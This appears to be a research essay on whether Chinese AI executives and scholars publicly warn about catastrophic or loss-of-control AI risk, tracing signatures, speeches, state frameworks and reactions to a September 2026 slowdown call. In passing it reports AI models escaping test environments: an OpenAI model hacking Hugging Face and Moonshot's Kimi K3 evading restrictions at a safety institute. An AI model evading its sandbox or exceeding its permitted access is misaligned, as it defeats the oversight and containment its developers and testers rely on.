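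Concordia AI's account of the conference doesn't highlight a comparable warning from any sitting head of a Chinese AI company. It concentrates on the three flagship sessions, and there were more than a hundred smaller forums, so one of them may still have given such a warning. But the account shows that a scientist had just mentioned loss of control at the main forum, so a chief executive who wanted to do the same in Shanghai that week would not have been the first.

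The closest parallel to a company head was Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. The laboratory took step three in writing when it and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for AI that copies itself, deceives strategically or colludes with other systems. But the laboratory is a research institution, so Zhou does not meet the definition of a sitting CEO.

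### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon backed him. The heads of Chinese AI companies now had an obvious occasion to agree or disagree with their closest foreign counterparts.

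The Chinese answer came mainly from the state. Besides the foreign ministry's complaint about fearmongering, *China Daily* called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance in a 14 September editorial, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Four days later, Global Times published *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), for which reporters interviewed Chinese technology analysts and concluded that the Americans wanted to protect their market position.

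Neither the Straits Times article nor 吕 quotes the head of a Chinese company. 吕 names supporters and opponents of a slowdown at length, but her subject is the split in Silicon Valley, so she had no particular reason to ask anyone in Beijing or Hangzhou.

The closest thing to a company reply came from a DeepSeek engineer who had helped build its V4.1 models, not from the company's head. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia, he dismissed the idea because he doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI would keep the most capable systems open to others at a reasonable price. His objection was about who would control the technology and what it would cost, and in this account he did not say that the danger was imaginary.

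NDTV Profit also treats the release of 16 Chinese models in a single month as a sign of little interest in slowing down. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies take many months to prepare a model, and most of the 16 must have been far along before Amodei published anything.

Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Chinese AI experts, as well as the state and the companies, rejected the American call to slow down, and that the experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures.

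The lack of replies is weak evidence of what Chinese executives believe about risk. In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers so that the United States would keep its lead. He also proposed an American-led body to set standards for the most advanced AI, as 吕 explains. To endorse the plan, a Chinese chief executive would have had to support restrictions on his own company and go against his country's foreign ministry.

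A company head could still have agreed with Amodei about the danger while criticising the American plan, and he could have quoted a Chinese document in support. On the day of the *China Daily* editorial, an official standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework described AI as tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, and called for vigilance in case the technology outran human control. That was one of the dangers Amodei had cited.

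Chief executives could also openly ridicule the idea of AI catastrophe. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from Eric Xu of Huawei and is much milder. He has only doubted that Chinese AI is advanced enough yet to pose such risks, which leaves open the possibility that it will be one day.

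### Company by company

The table gives the strongest evidence for each head. For the heads of the five companies in the fourth row, that evidence is that their names do not appear on the first four IDAIS lists.

| Company | Head | Strongest statement | Date and setting | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | Signed the call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence | October 2025, open letter | 4 |
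| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | None in the FLI Index | Three editions, evidence to June 2026 | None |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | None in the FLI Index, which describes the leadership as rarely engaging | Two editions, evidence to June 2026 | None |
| Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax | Robin Li, Pony Ma, Liang Rubo, Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie | No IDAIS signature; outside the FLI Index | IDAIS, October 2023 to July 2025 | Open |
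| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | No signature; heard the scientists present their red lines | March 2024, IDAIS in Beijing | Open |
| RealAI | Tian Tian | Signed two IDAIS statements | Between October 2023 and July 2025 | At least 3 |

"Open" means the person may have given a warning in a speech or interview that would not appear in the Index or a list of signatures. Kai-Fu Lee also counts as open, because he met the scientists in Beijing only after they had finished their text.

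Senior people who work under or alongside the chief executive have sometimes gone further. Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo of StepFun each signed one of the dialogues' statements. Zhu signed the Shanghai statement, which Concordia AI quotes as warning that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Like Tang Jie at Z.ai, they show that working for a Chinese AI company does not by itself prevent someone from signing a warning at step three.

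The general claim that Chinese CEOs are silent is therefore false. Zhang Peng has gone as far as the most alarmed professors, at least in the statements he has signed, and Tian Tian, who heads a smaller company, has reached step three. The claim fits Liang Wenfeng well and Eddie Wu fairly well, but the evidence for both comes from one organisation with limited access to Chinese sources. It remains unproven for the heads of Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax. It is safer to say that, among the heads of the eight large developers, only Zhang is listed as a signatory of the dialogues' first four statements, and that the Index lists nothing similar for Liang or Wu.

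## What changes when an executive leaves the company

If running a company keeps people from warning about catastrophe, executives should start to warn about it after they leave. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both left senior posts at Chinese technology companies and later signed statements at steps three and four. But both signed nothing until years after leaving, and both still sit on company boards.

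### How a job shapes what a person says

Listeners assume that a senior executive speaks for the company. In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-led consortium on AI ethics. In the announcement Zhang Ya-Qin, then Baidu's president, was speaking for Baidu when he said that safety, fairness and transparency deserved attention at the start of "every project or system we build". If he had added that AI might cause human extinction, readers would have taken this as Baidu's opinion of its own products.

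The company also suffers if an executive's words cause trouble. In an interview a month earlier, Synced's *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018), Zhang explained that a hacker could disable a car's brakes, and that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make an AI system mistake it for a speed limit sign. Zhang was responsible for Baidu's self-driving cars, so he followed these warnings with reassurance. He said that friendly hackers had attacked Baidu's driving platform and helped make it robust, and that more than half of its code was related to security. An executive can safely describe a danger that the company is already fixing, but no company can say it has a fix for loss of control.

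An executive's job also affects what people ask him. The published version of Simonite's interview with Zhang, *The President of Search Giant Baidu Has Global Plans* (2017), contains eight questions. They are about foreign markets, revenue, recruitment and self-driving cars, and none is about danger. An executive can go for years without mentioning catastrophe if nobody asks him about it, whatever he believes.

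### Zhang Ya-Qin at Baidu and at Tsinghua

The table sets some of Zhang's statements as president of Baidu beside later ones.

| Date | Post | Occasion | Danger he named or endorsed | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | President of Baidu | Conference panel in Beijing | None beyond outdated skills | None |
| September 2018 | President of Baidu | Interview on security | Hacked cars, fooled image recognition | 1–2 |
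| December 2020 | Professor at Tsinghua | Forum on AI governance | Bias, data leaks, job losses, military use | 1 |
| January 2021 | Professor at Tsinghua | World Economic Forum | Biased data, breaches of privacy | 1 |
| May 2023 | Professor at Tsinghua | *Statement on AI Risk* | Extinction | 4 |
| March 2024 | Professor at Tsinghua | China Development Forum | AI in robots, brains, finance and armies | 2 at most |
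| October 2025 | Professor at Tsinghua | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Extinction, with a call to stop | 4 |

While Zhang was at Baidu, he certainly knew that some people feared an AI catastrophe. The Beijing conference in April 2017 opened with a video in which Stephen Hawking warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and that superintelligent systems might escape human control. The transcript in 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲* (2017) also includes Hawking's answers to questions from Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs. Zhang asked about what would come after data-driven computing and AI as a way of understanding the universe. He had probably submitted his question before he heard the speech, so it doesn't show that he was avoiding the subject of catastrophe.

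On the panel that followed, he described Baidu's plan to build the Windows or iOS of the AI age, according to the transcript in 活动家's *GMIC2017大会嘉宾演讲* (2017). He told students they had to learn faster than the machines or the machines would push them out.

A month earlier, Zhang had joined a panel at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business people in southern China. The Boao Forum for Asia's summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists as a key point that AI replaces people only in science fiction films. It attributes that view to other speakers, including Wang Xiaochuan, chief executive of the search company Sogou, and records only technical remarks from Zhang. Academics were not all concerned in 2017 either, since Lu Bai, a Tsinghua professor on the panel, said that AI was "absolutely not" likely to replace people.

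### ChatGPT came between the job and the warning

Zhang retired from Baidu in October 2019 and joined Tsinghua two months later. If the presidency had been the only thing stopping him from warning about AI catastrophe, he should have started fairly soon after he left.

In *Speech on AI governance at Tsinghua Univ*, Zhang (2020) listed self-driving cars, biological computing, face recognition and the elimination of jobs among the most pressing issues. He called the military use of AI "arguably the most difficult and critically important topic of all", but named no catastrophe that might result from it. He also described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, as the state of the art and said he was "super excited" about the power of AI.

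The following month, at an online session of the World Economic Forum, the moderator asked Zhang what would best ensure the responsible use of AI in the near term, and suggested international red lines as one possibility. Zhang recommended open dialogue, along with technical tools to reduce bias and protect privacy. Tsinghua University's *张亚勤院长* (2021) records the exchange. Less than three years later, he helped convene the Oxford meeting, whose statement included red lines.

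Zhang Yaqin was also under less commercial pressure by then. 勃潺 (2021) reported in *独家对话张亚勤* that balancing costs against returns was no longer one of Zhang's main concerns because he now worked in research. At the conference where 勃潺 interviewed him, Zhang spoke about green computing and the life sciences.

His first clear warning of extinction in this record is therefore the statement he signed in May 2023, three and a half years after he left Baidu and six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Leaving the company was not enough by itself. The timing suggests that progress in AI changed his mind, or at least made the subject respectable.

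Leaving the company may still have been necessary for speaking freely. Robin Li, who was running Baidu when ChatGPT appeared, saw the same progress from inside the company. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reports that he told a congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023 that the greatest danger for humanity lay in stagnation and a lack of invention, not in the uncertainty that innovation brings. Less than two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction, signed by a former colleague of Li's, which ranked AI with nuclear war.

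This is what one would expect if Li's job kept him quiet, but he may also just disagree with Zhang. Li had heard the case for concern by 2015, when he interviewed Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Musk told him that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge"* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In an interview with Fortune China (2016), Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, explained why he thought fears of an AI catastrophe were unrealistic. So Baidu's leaders could discuss catastrophe in public, at least to dismiss it. Zhang does not seem to have publicly taken either side at the time.

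The move to Tsinghua may also have changed what Zhang believed. In his 2020 speech he described his institute as one of three complementary institutes, and named Fu Ying and Xue Lan as leaders of the one for international governance. Zhang, Fu and Xue all later signed statements from the dialogues. Zhang was already interested in the subject while at Baidu, when Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018) called him a key figure in US-China cooperation on AI ethics. But at Tsinghua he had colleagues who worked on the risks for a living, and they may have persuaded him of views he had not held before.

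His own remarks have changed much less than the statements he signs. In 2018 he described security problems spreading from computers to phones and then to cars, and expected new ones as the internet entered the physical world. The three layers of risk in his 2024 speech extend the same idea. According to Yicai, he wanted scientists and entrepreneurs to "simultaneously develop and govern" the technology. He could have said most of this as president of Baidu, but it is much harder to imagine him signing the *Statement on Superintelligence* in that job.

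### Zhang Hongjiang's route was similar

Zhang Hongjiang ran Kingsoft as chief executive from October 2011 to November 2016, according to *Dr. HongJiang Zhang*, a profile on the carmaker XPeng's website, and became a venture partner at Source Code Capital the following month.

Zhang Hongjiang shared the stage with Zhang Ya-Qin in April 2017, five months after leaving Kingsoft, although the organisers still billed him as its chief executive. He argued that China's data and talent gave it a very good chance to lead the world in AI. TechNode (2017) attributed this argument to Zhang Ya-Qin and contrasted it with Hawking's warning, but the transcript in 活动家 shows that Zhang Hongjiang made it. He also predicted that AI would help people, replace them and surpass them, which he presented as an opportunity for entrepreneurs.

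Zhang Hongjiang founded the research institute BAAI in 2018 and signed the Oxford statement in 2023, almost seven years after he stopped running Kingsoft. Like Zhang Ya-Qin, he issued his warning long after leaving his company and soon after ChatGPT was released.

By September 2026 he was speaking far more bluntly. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, he argued that developers should put more energy and resources into testing models than into extending their abilities. He pointed out that most research money for nuclear power stations now goes into safety. He said AI would be harder to control because software leaves no physical traces that satellites or seismic monitors can detect, and because the companies developing it put commercial success first. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said.

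The interview's reference to survival puts it at step four, further than any of Zhang Ya-Qin's speeches covered here. He had not changed jobs since the previous winter. TMTPost's account of a conversation in December 2025 leads with his view that superintelligence could reduce the number of human jobs. In the September interview he dwelt on an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It worried him that nobody had designed the model to do harm. News about AI seems to explain better than any change of employer when both men became more outspoken.

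### Neither man has left business

Zhang Ya-Qin is a director of four listed companies. Horizon Robotics' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the dates:

- Chinasoft International, an IT services company, since December 2008
- AsiaInfo Technologies, which makes software for telecoms operators, since December 2018
- Horizon Robotics, which makes chips and software for driver assistance, since January 2020
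- WPP, the British advertising group, since January 2021

He joined two of these boards before he left Baidu. He joined Horizon's board within about three months after leaving, and the company's founder, Kai Yu, had helped start Baidu's self-driving project in 2013. A Horizon Robotics notice (2026) still lists Zhang as a board member on 19 August. He chairs Baidu's Apollo alliance for self-driving cars, which has more than 200 partners worldwide, according to his biography at Tsinghua AIR, the institute he directs.

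The institute is close to industry too. In a 2021 newsletter, Tsinghua AIR said its task was to use AI to upgrade industry, described universities and companies as twin engines of innovation, and introduced a team for working with business. Its November newsletter introduced researchers who had come from SenseTime, Tencent, Lenovo and the online retailer JD. Xianyuan Zhan, who came from JD, signed the *Statement on AI Risk* along with Zhang. It is unclear how much of the institute's money comes from companies and whether its researchers have spun out businesses. Company funding or spinoffs could give Zhang a larger stake in the industry than his directorships do.

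Zhang Hongjiang's ties are at least as strong. Besides his work at Source Code, he advises the Carlyle Group, an American investment firm. XPeng lists him as one of its own directors and as a director of the smartwatch maker Zepp Health and of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. He also chairs AAC Technologies, which makes phone components.

These men gave up executive posts but kept substantial business interests, so they haven't left business, and that can't be why they speak freely. Horizon's report describes Zhang Ya-Qin's job there as providing independent opinion and judgment to the board. Nobody expects an independent director to speak for the company in public, so his signature on an open letter does not commit Horizon to anything.

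The two men's directorships are limited evidence, though, because their warnings mostly don't threaten these companies. None of the companies is among the eight large developers, and a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect a maker of car chips or phone components. A director of DeepSeek or Moonshot who signed the same texts would be a better comparison.

### Who gets asked

Few chief executives appear on the IDAIS lists, partly because the dialogues are for scientists. Zhang Ya-Qin helped to found them, according to Tsinghua University, so he presumably has a say in whom the organisers invite. His presence is therefore stronger evidence of his convictions than a guest's would be. The organisers did not exclude companies, as Zhang Peng's signature shows, but other company heads may have declined an invitation or never received one, so we can infer little about Robin Li from his absence.

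The *Statement on AI Risk* is a better test. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, so a Chinese chief executive could not have thought it was only for professors. The absence of Chinese chief executives is therefore more significant here, although the Center for AI Safety may have had few contacts among Chinese companies. Four of the first fifty signatories were from mainland institutions, and two of them, Zhang and Zhan, had worked at the same institute. It seems more likely that colleagues passed the statement to each other than that the Center systematically canvassed people in Chinese AI.

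Anyone could sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but a chief executive who thought extinction possible could still refuse to endorse a ban on superintelligence. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk would have been much easier for a chief executive to sign, but he may never have received it.

Politicians and journalists also choose their speakers, and scholars get questions about AI risk as part of their job. Tsinghua University reported that the title of Senator Sanders's meeting in Washington included "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence", so Xue Lan could hardly have attended without facing the subject. In July 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with him about the risks of AI. The headline, which Pekingnology translated, was a question about what people should do when AI challenges human agency.

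The 2017 Beijing panel shows how much a speaker's comments on AI risk can depend on the question. Kai-Fu Lee, then running an investment firm, opened by saying that he looked about ten years ahead and would leave anything further off to Hawking and the scholars. The moderator's last question to Zhang Ya-Qin was about recruiting, but she later asked Lee how people should adapt, given Hawking's worry that technology was outpacing them. Lee rejected the idea that AI meant the end for humanity, but added that the leading AI scientists would have to make sure it did not get out of control.

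## How a university or an approved forum protects a speaker

A professor who signs a warning about AI by himself, or gives one in reply to a moderator's question, has to answer for it alone. But if a government-backed institute hosted the meeting, officials listened to the text and his university announced the news, anyone who wanted to reprimand him would also have to explain why all of them went along. The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, shows how this support builds up.

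### One statement, from the hosts to the officials

The Safe AI Forum, a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, organised the Beijing meeting with BAAI. Singer and colleagues class BAAI among China's government-backed research centres, so the Chinese partner already had official standing. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and its current chairman, Huang Tiejun, both took part. Invitations to Chinese scientists presumably came partly from people they knew, since Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had helped found the dialogues.

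The participants spent the first day at a hotel beside the Summer Palace, where they compared safety research and possible forms of regulation and finished their statement on red lines. They met senior Chinese officials on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This order let the scientists say the text was their own and let the officials listen to it without having approved it, though the officials may have seen a draft earlier.

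The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". They didn't name the officials, and they had good reason to present the meeting as a success. A Chinese signatory could still point to that report if anyone later questioned his signature.

Later that month, three of the participants took the discussion to a Chinese audience. Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, spoke on a panel in Beijing hosted by The Intellectual, a non-profit that publishes about science on the messaging app WeChat. The moderator, Zhou Zhonghe, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and to the country's top political advisory body. Bit Wise (2024) translated the panel discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*. Zhang said he had heard that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He asked whether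 AI developers should spend at least 10 or 15 percent on safety, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction". His much blunter interview came more than two years later, in September 2026.

Li had helped draft the same statement and sat on the same stage, but his remarks in the highlights are about business. He argued that whether a company releases its models openly depends on its market position. When OpenAI's video model Sora overtook ByteDance's system, his first feeling was that ByteDance had to move quickly because competition was so fierce. The forum protected both men equally, but Li, who had a company job, did not use that protection to talk about extinction. Two speakers are too few to prove much, and Li was not a chief executive.

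The dialogues' participants met more senior officials in 2025. Just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao and the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai the same week. Concordia AI notes that the official summary of the meeting with Chen doesn't specify which AI risks they discussed. Hinton spoke mostly about loss of control in public that week, so he probably raised it with Chen too.

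### Tsinghua claims the London declaration

Tsinghua University publicised the London meeting of April 2026, though it could easily have ignored it. The meeting had no Chinese host, and the Safe AI Forum organised it with an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. Tsinghua published an announcement in English on 3 June, with a headline that begins with "Tsinghua experts" and puts "global AI leaders" after them. The text lists the Tsinghua posts of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and a photograph shows both men in the front row with Bengio and Russell.

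The announcement also repeats the warning about "potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems" and links to the full declaration. It credits a correspondent, an editor and a reviewer, so at least three people at the university handled it before publication. Anyone who objected to Yao's signature would also be objecting to something his university had publicized.

People at Tsinghua also knew the organisers well. In March 2026, the month before the London meeting, the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to the College of AI to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, had posted a notice about the 2024 Venice meeting that detailed its sessions on early warning thresholds and verification.

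An announcement published weeks after a speaker signed a statement can't have protected him at the time. But Yao and Zhang had seen the university publicise the Oxford and Venice statements, so by 2026 they could expect it to publicise another. A scholar at a university that didn't usually publicise such statements would be taking a greater risk.

Chinese media add to the publicity. After Senator Sanders met with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi in April 2026, the scholars' appearance abroad became ordinary news in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that a prominent Chinese commentary spread across several websites, stressing Sanders's fears of existential risk and his proposal for an international treaty.

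### The policy entrepreneurs

Singer and colleagues call people like Fu Ying, Yao and Xue "policy entrepreneurs", a political science term for people who promote an idea until a government takes it up but have no power to decide the matter themselves. Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese group as having both government connections and international expertise.

Fu, the former vice minister, had the strongest background in government. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable.

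Yao brought scientific prestige. Many of the people who run or work at leading Chinese AI start-ups studied in the Yao Class, his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua. He could meet Bengio and Hinton abroad as an equal because all three had won the Turing Award.

Xue had experience turning such concerns into policy documents. He chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms in 2021, which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He also heads a master's programme at Tsinghua where about 80 percent of students come from outside China.

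Foreign scientists want to meet Chinese experts whom Beijing listens to, and Beijing needs experts who get those invitations, so standing at home and standing abroad strengthen each other. A warning that Chinese and foreign scientists sign together abroad can then be presented in China as an international consensus rather than a complaint by a few professors.

CnAISDA grew out of this position. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI, and some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to say so in public. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks it meant.

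Several groups then competed for the role, with new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a Chinese research network on AI development and safety. The network appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It included most of the competing groups, so the government didn't have to choose a winner.

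CnAISDA has important members but is a small organisation. When Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. However, its founding document calls for early warning about AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version includes both adjectives.

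Fu Ying wrote in February 2025 that the CnAISDA network had government support, but she did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at that agency, told the World AI Conference that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement is consistent with the guess about the planning agency but doesn't prove it, or show who, if anyone, approves what the members say.

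Yao and Zeng had signed their warnings by 2023, before the network existed, so it can't explain how the warnings began. They and their colleagues helped build the protection they now have. The government had its own reason to support them. According to Singer and colleagues, it mainly wanted China to take part in the international discussion, while its priority at home was economic growth. Its protection for the scholars may therefore depend on how useful they are abroad.

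### What people have said on official stages

The World AI Conference is the closest thing China has to an official stage for AI. Premier Li Qiang spoke there in July 2024, and so did Yao, who said that humanity had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than itself. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was no question about it. Singer and colleagues quote Yao's speech.

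That is step four on the scale of warnings, and it came a year before Yao's milder remark that large models would deceive people, so his public language has not steadily grown sharper. One of his strongest warnings came at a state-backed event in China.

Zhang Ya-Qin also said more than usual at this conference. At a safety forum run there by Concordia AI, he listed among his main concerns loss of control and "the existential risks from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work). His remedies were familiar, including clear red lines and devoting 10 percent of research effort to safety. But he had named no catastrophe at the China Development Forum, which is just as official. Both events had the same official approval, so the difference was probably that the safety forum's audience had come to hear about AI safety.

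### Official wording is open to everyone

The table sets official wording beside the scholars' warnings.

| Date | Who | Danger or principle |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry, advised by Xue Lan | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi at the UN Security Council | Human extinction |
| October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others in Oxford | Existential risk within decades |
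| July 2024 | Yao in Shanghai | Elimination of humans |
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | AI that copies itself and competes with people for control |
| September 2025 | Second framework | A sudden leap in intelligence, then a search for power |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping in Shanghai | Loss of control |
| September 2026 | Third framework | AI that may outrun human control |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal | A threat to human survival |

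The scholars usually warned of AI catastrophe before officials did. When Zeng warned the Security Council of extinction, the main official text he could draw on was a general principle about human control. The first framework came more than a year later. Its second version made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, and a later commentary on the regulator's website referred to AI "breaking loose", as The Straits Times reports.

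Xi gave the subject more authority when he said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. In January, he had raised the danger of losing control of future technologies in general.

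Arcesati also warns against reading too much into the words, because "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not sure that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' fear that a system will pursue goals its makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a real change of emphasis and attributes it to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged behind, leaders could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem.

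The *Qiushi* article of mid-November 2026 removes some of this doubt. It was about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may still take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

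Robin Li or Eddie Wu could also quote any of this official wording, so its availability can't by itself explain why chief executives use it less than scholars do.

However, a chief executive who uses the same words is in a more awkward position. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. A chief executive who quotes the guidelines invites people to ask whether his own agents comply, whereas a professor who quotes them is only agreeing with the regulator. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. After that, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, could no longer discuss loss of control as a problem that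 only other companies had.

A chief executive also lacks the protection that a university gives its professors. People expect professors to have their own opinions, so Tsinghua can announce Yao's signature without adopting everything he signed. Alibaba could not do this for Wu, its chief executive, even if an approved forum made it acceptable for him to raise the subject.

### Where the cover ends

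Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September 2026 essay suggests what the government won't support. Besides asking companies to slow down, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The foreign ministry complained about fearmongering when asked about the essay.

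The critics did not deny the danger. In its editorial against Amodei, Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

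That same weekend, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime's security, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen was particularly worried about what American models could do to China's critical infrastructure. An official can discuss a danger from abroad much more easily than one that a Chinese company might create.

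Beijing objected to slowing down on American terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question for Washington was what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help with safety while denying it the most advanced chips.

Some Chinese experts supported the official position. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times on 16 September, reported that they saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China and called for more coordination between the major economies. A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so the article shows what was easy to say that week but not what most scholars thought.

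Chinese academics could treat such proposals more calmly. A sober analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explained Anthropic's earlier call for a global pause. According to the analysis, if AI systems came to build their own successors, their abilities could grow faster than existing institutions could respond. In September, Zhang Hongjiang came close to arguing for a slowdown when he called for putting testing ahead of new abilities, but he did not endorse Amodei's plan.

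None of the five most outspoken scholars appears in this coverage as a supporter of the plan, although Zeng had called for a stop to superintelligence five months earlier. Perhaps nobody asked him, but backing Amodei would also have looked like backing his chip restrictions, and no Chinese university could comfortably have announced that on its website.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, spoke out without a university's protection. In a personal blog post of 13 September, he described an AI race he felt unable to leave and compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The post was still online five days later and had received sympathetic coverage in the state-owned Yicai, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu stopped himself once, while writing about communism, saying he was afraid the text wouldn't get past the censors.

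Speakers in China can cite official texts to support strong warnings about the danger of AI. They can also attack American companies without an institution's backing. Calling for a slowdown is riskier because it conflicts with the government's plans. Even the *Qiushi* article, which discussed human survival, did not call for a slower pace.

### Are the scholars messengers?

A sceptic could argue that these scholars are not speaking freely. They advise the government, work at universities whose presidents are party officials and belong to a network that represents China abroad, so their seemingly brave warnings might be messages that Beijing wants foreigners to hear.

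Dong (2025), in the Tsinghua essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, asks why countries that agree AI threatens their survival still refuse to cooperate. Scientists can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can prove whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so whoever defines the main risk gains power over the rules.

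Dong thinks governments and companies use this opening. When Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, they make their own technology companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have regulatory experience. China presents AI safety as a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong still wants solid technical research and safeguards however people define the risk, and doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary.

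Dong doesn't accuse Yao or Xue of anything in the essay, but the last example applies to them. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good, published in July 2024. Two months later, the international group of scientists in Venice centred its joint statement on the same idea, which Dong describes as a Chinese national narrative.

Fu Ying's article on CnAISDA also supports the sceptic. She defended open-source models against Bengio's warning that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She admitted that they are easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. She may well believe this, but the argument was also convenient for Chinese companies, because many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese.

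Zeng spoke of extinction three years before *Qiushi* wrote of a threat to human survival, which counts against the sceptic's view that he was a messenger repeating what the government had already decided to say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that scholars and other thinkers help to inspire and shape it. When official documents resemble scholars' speeches, the officials may have borrowed from the scholars.

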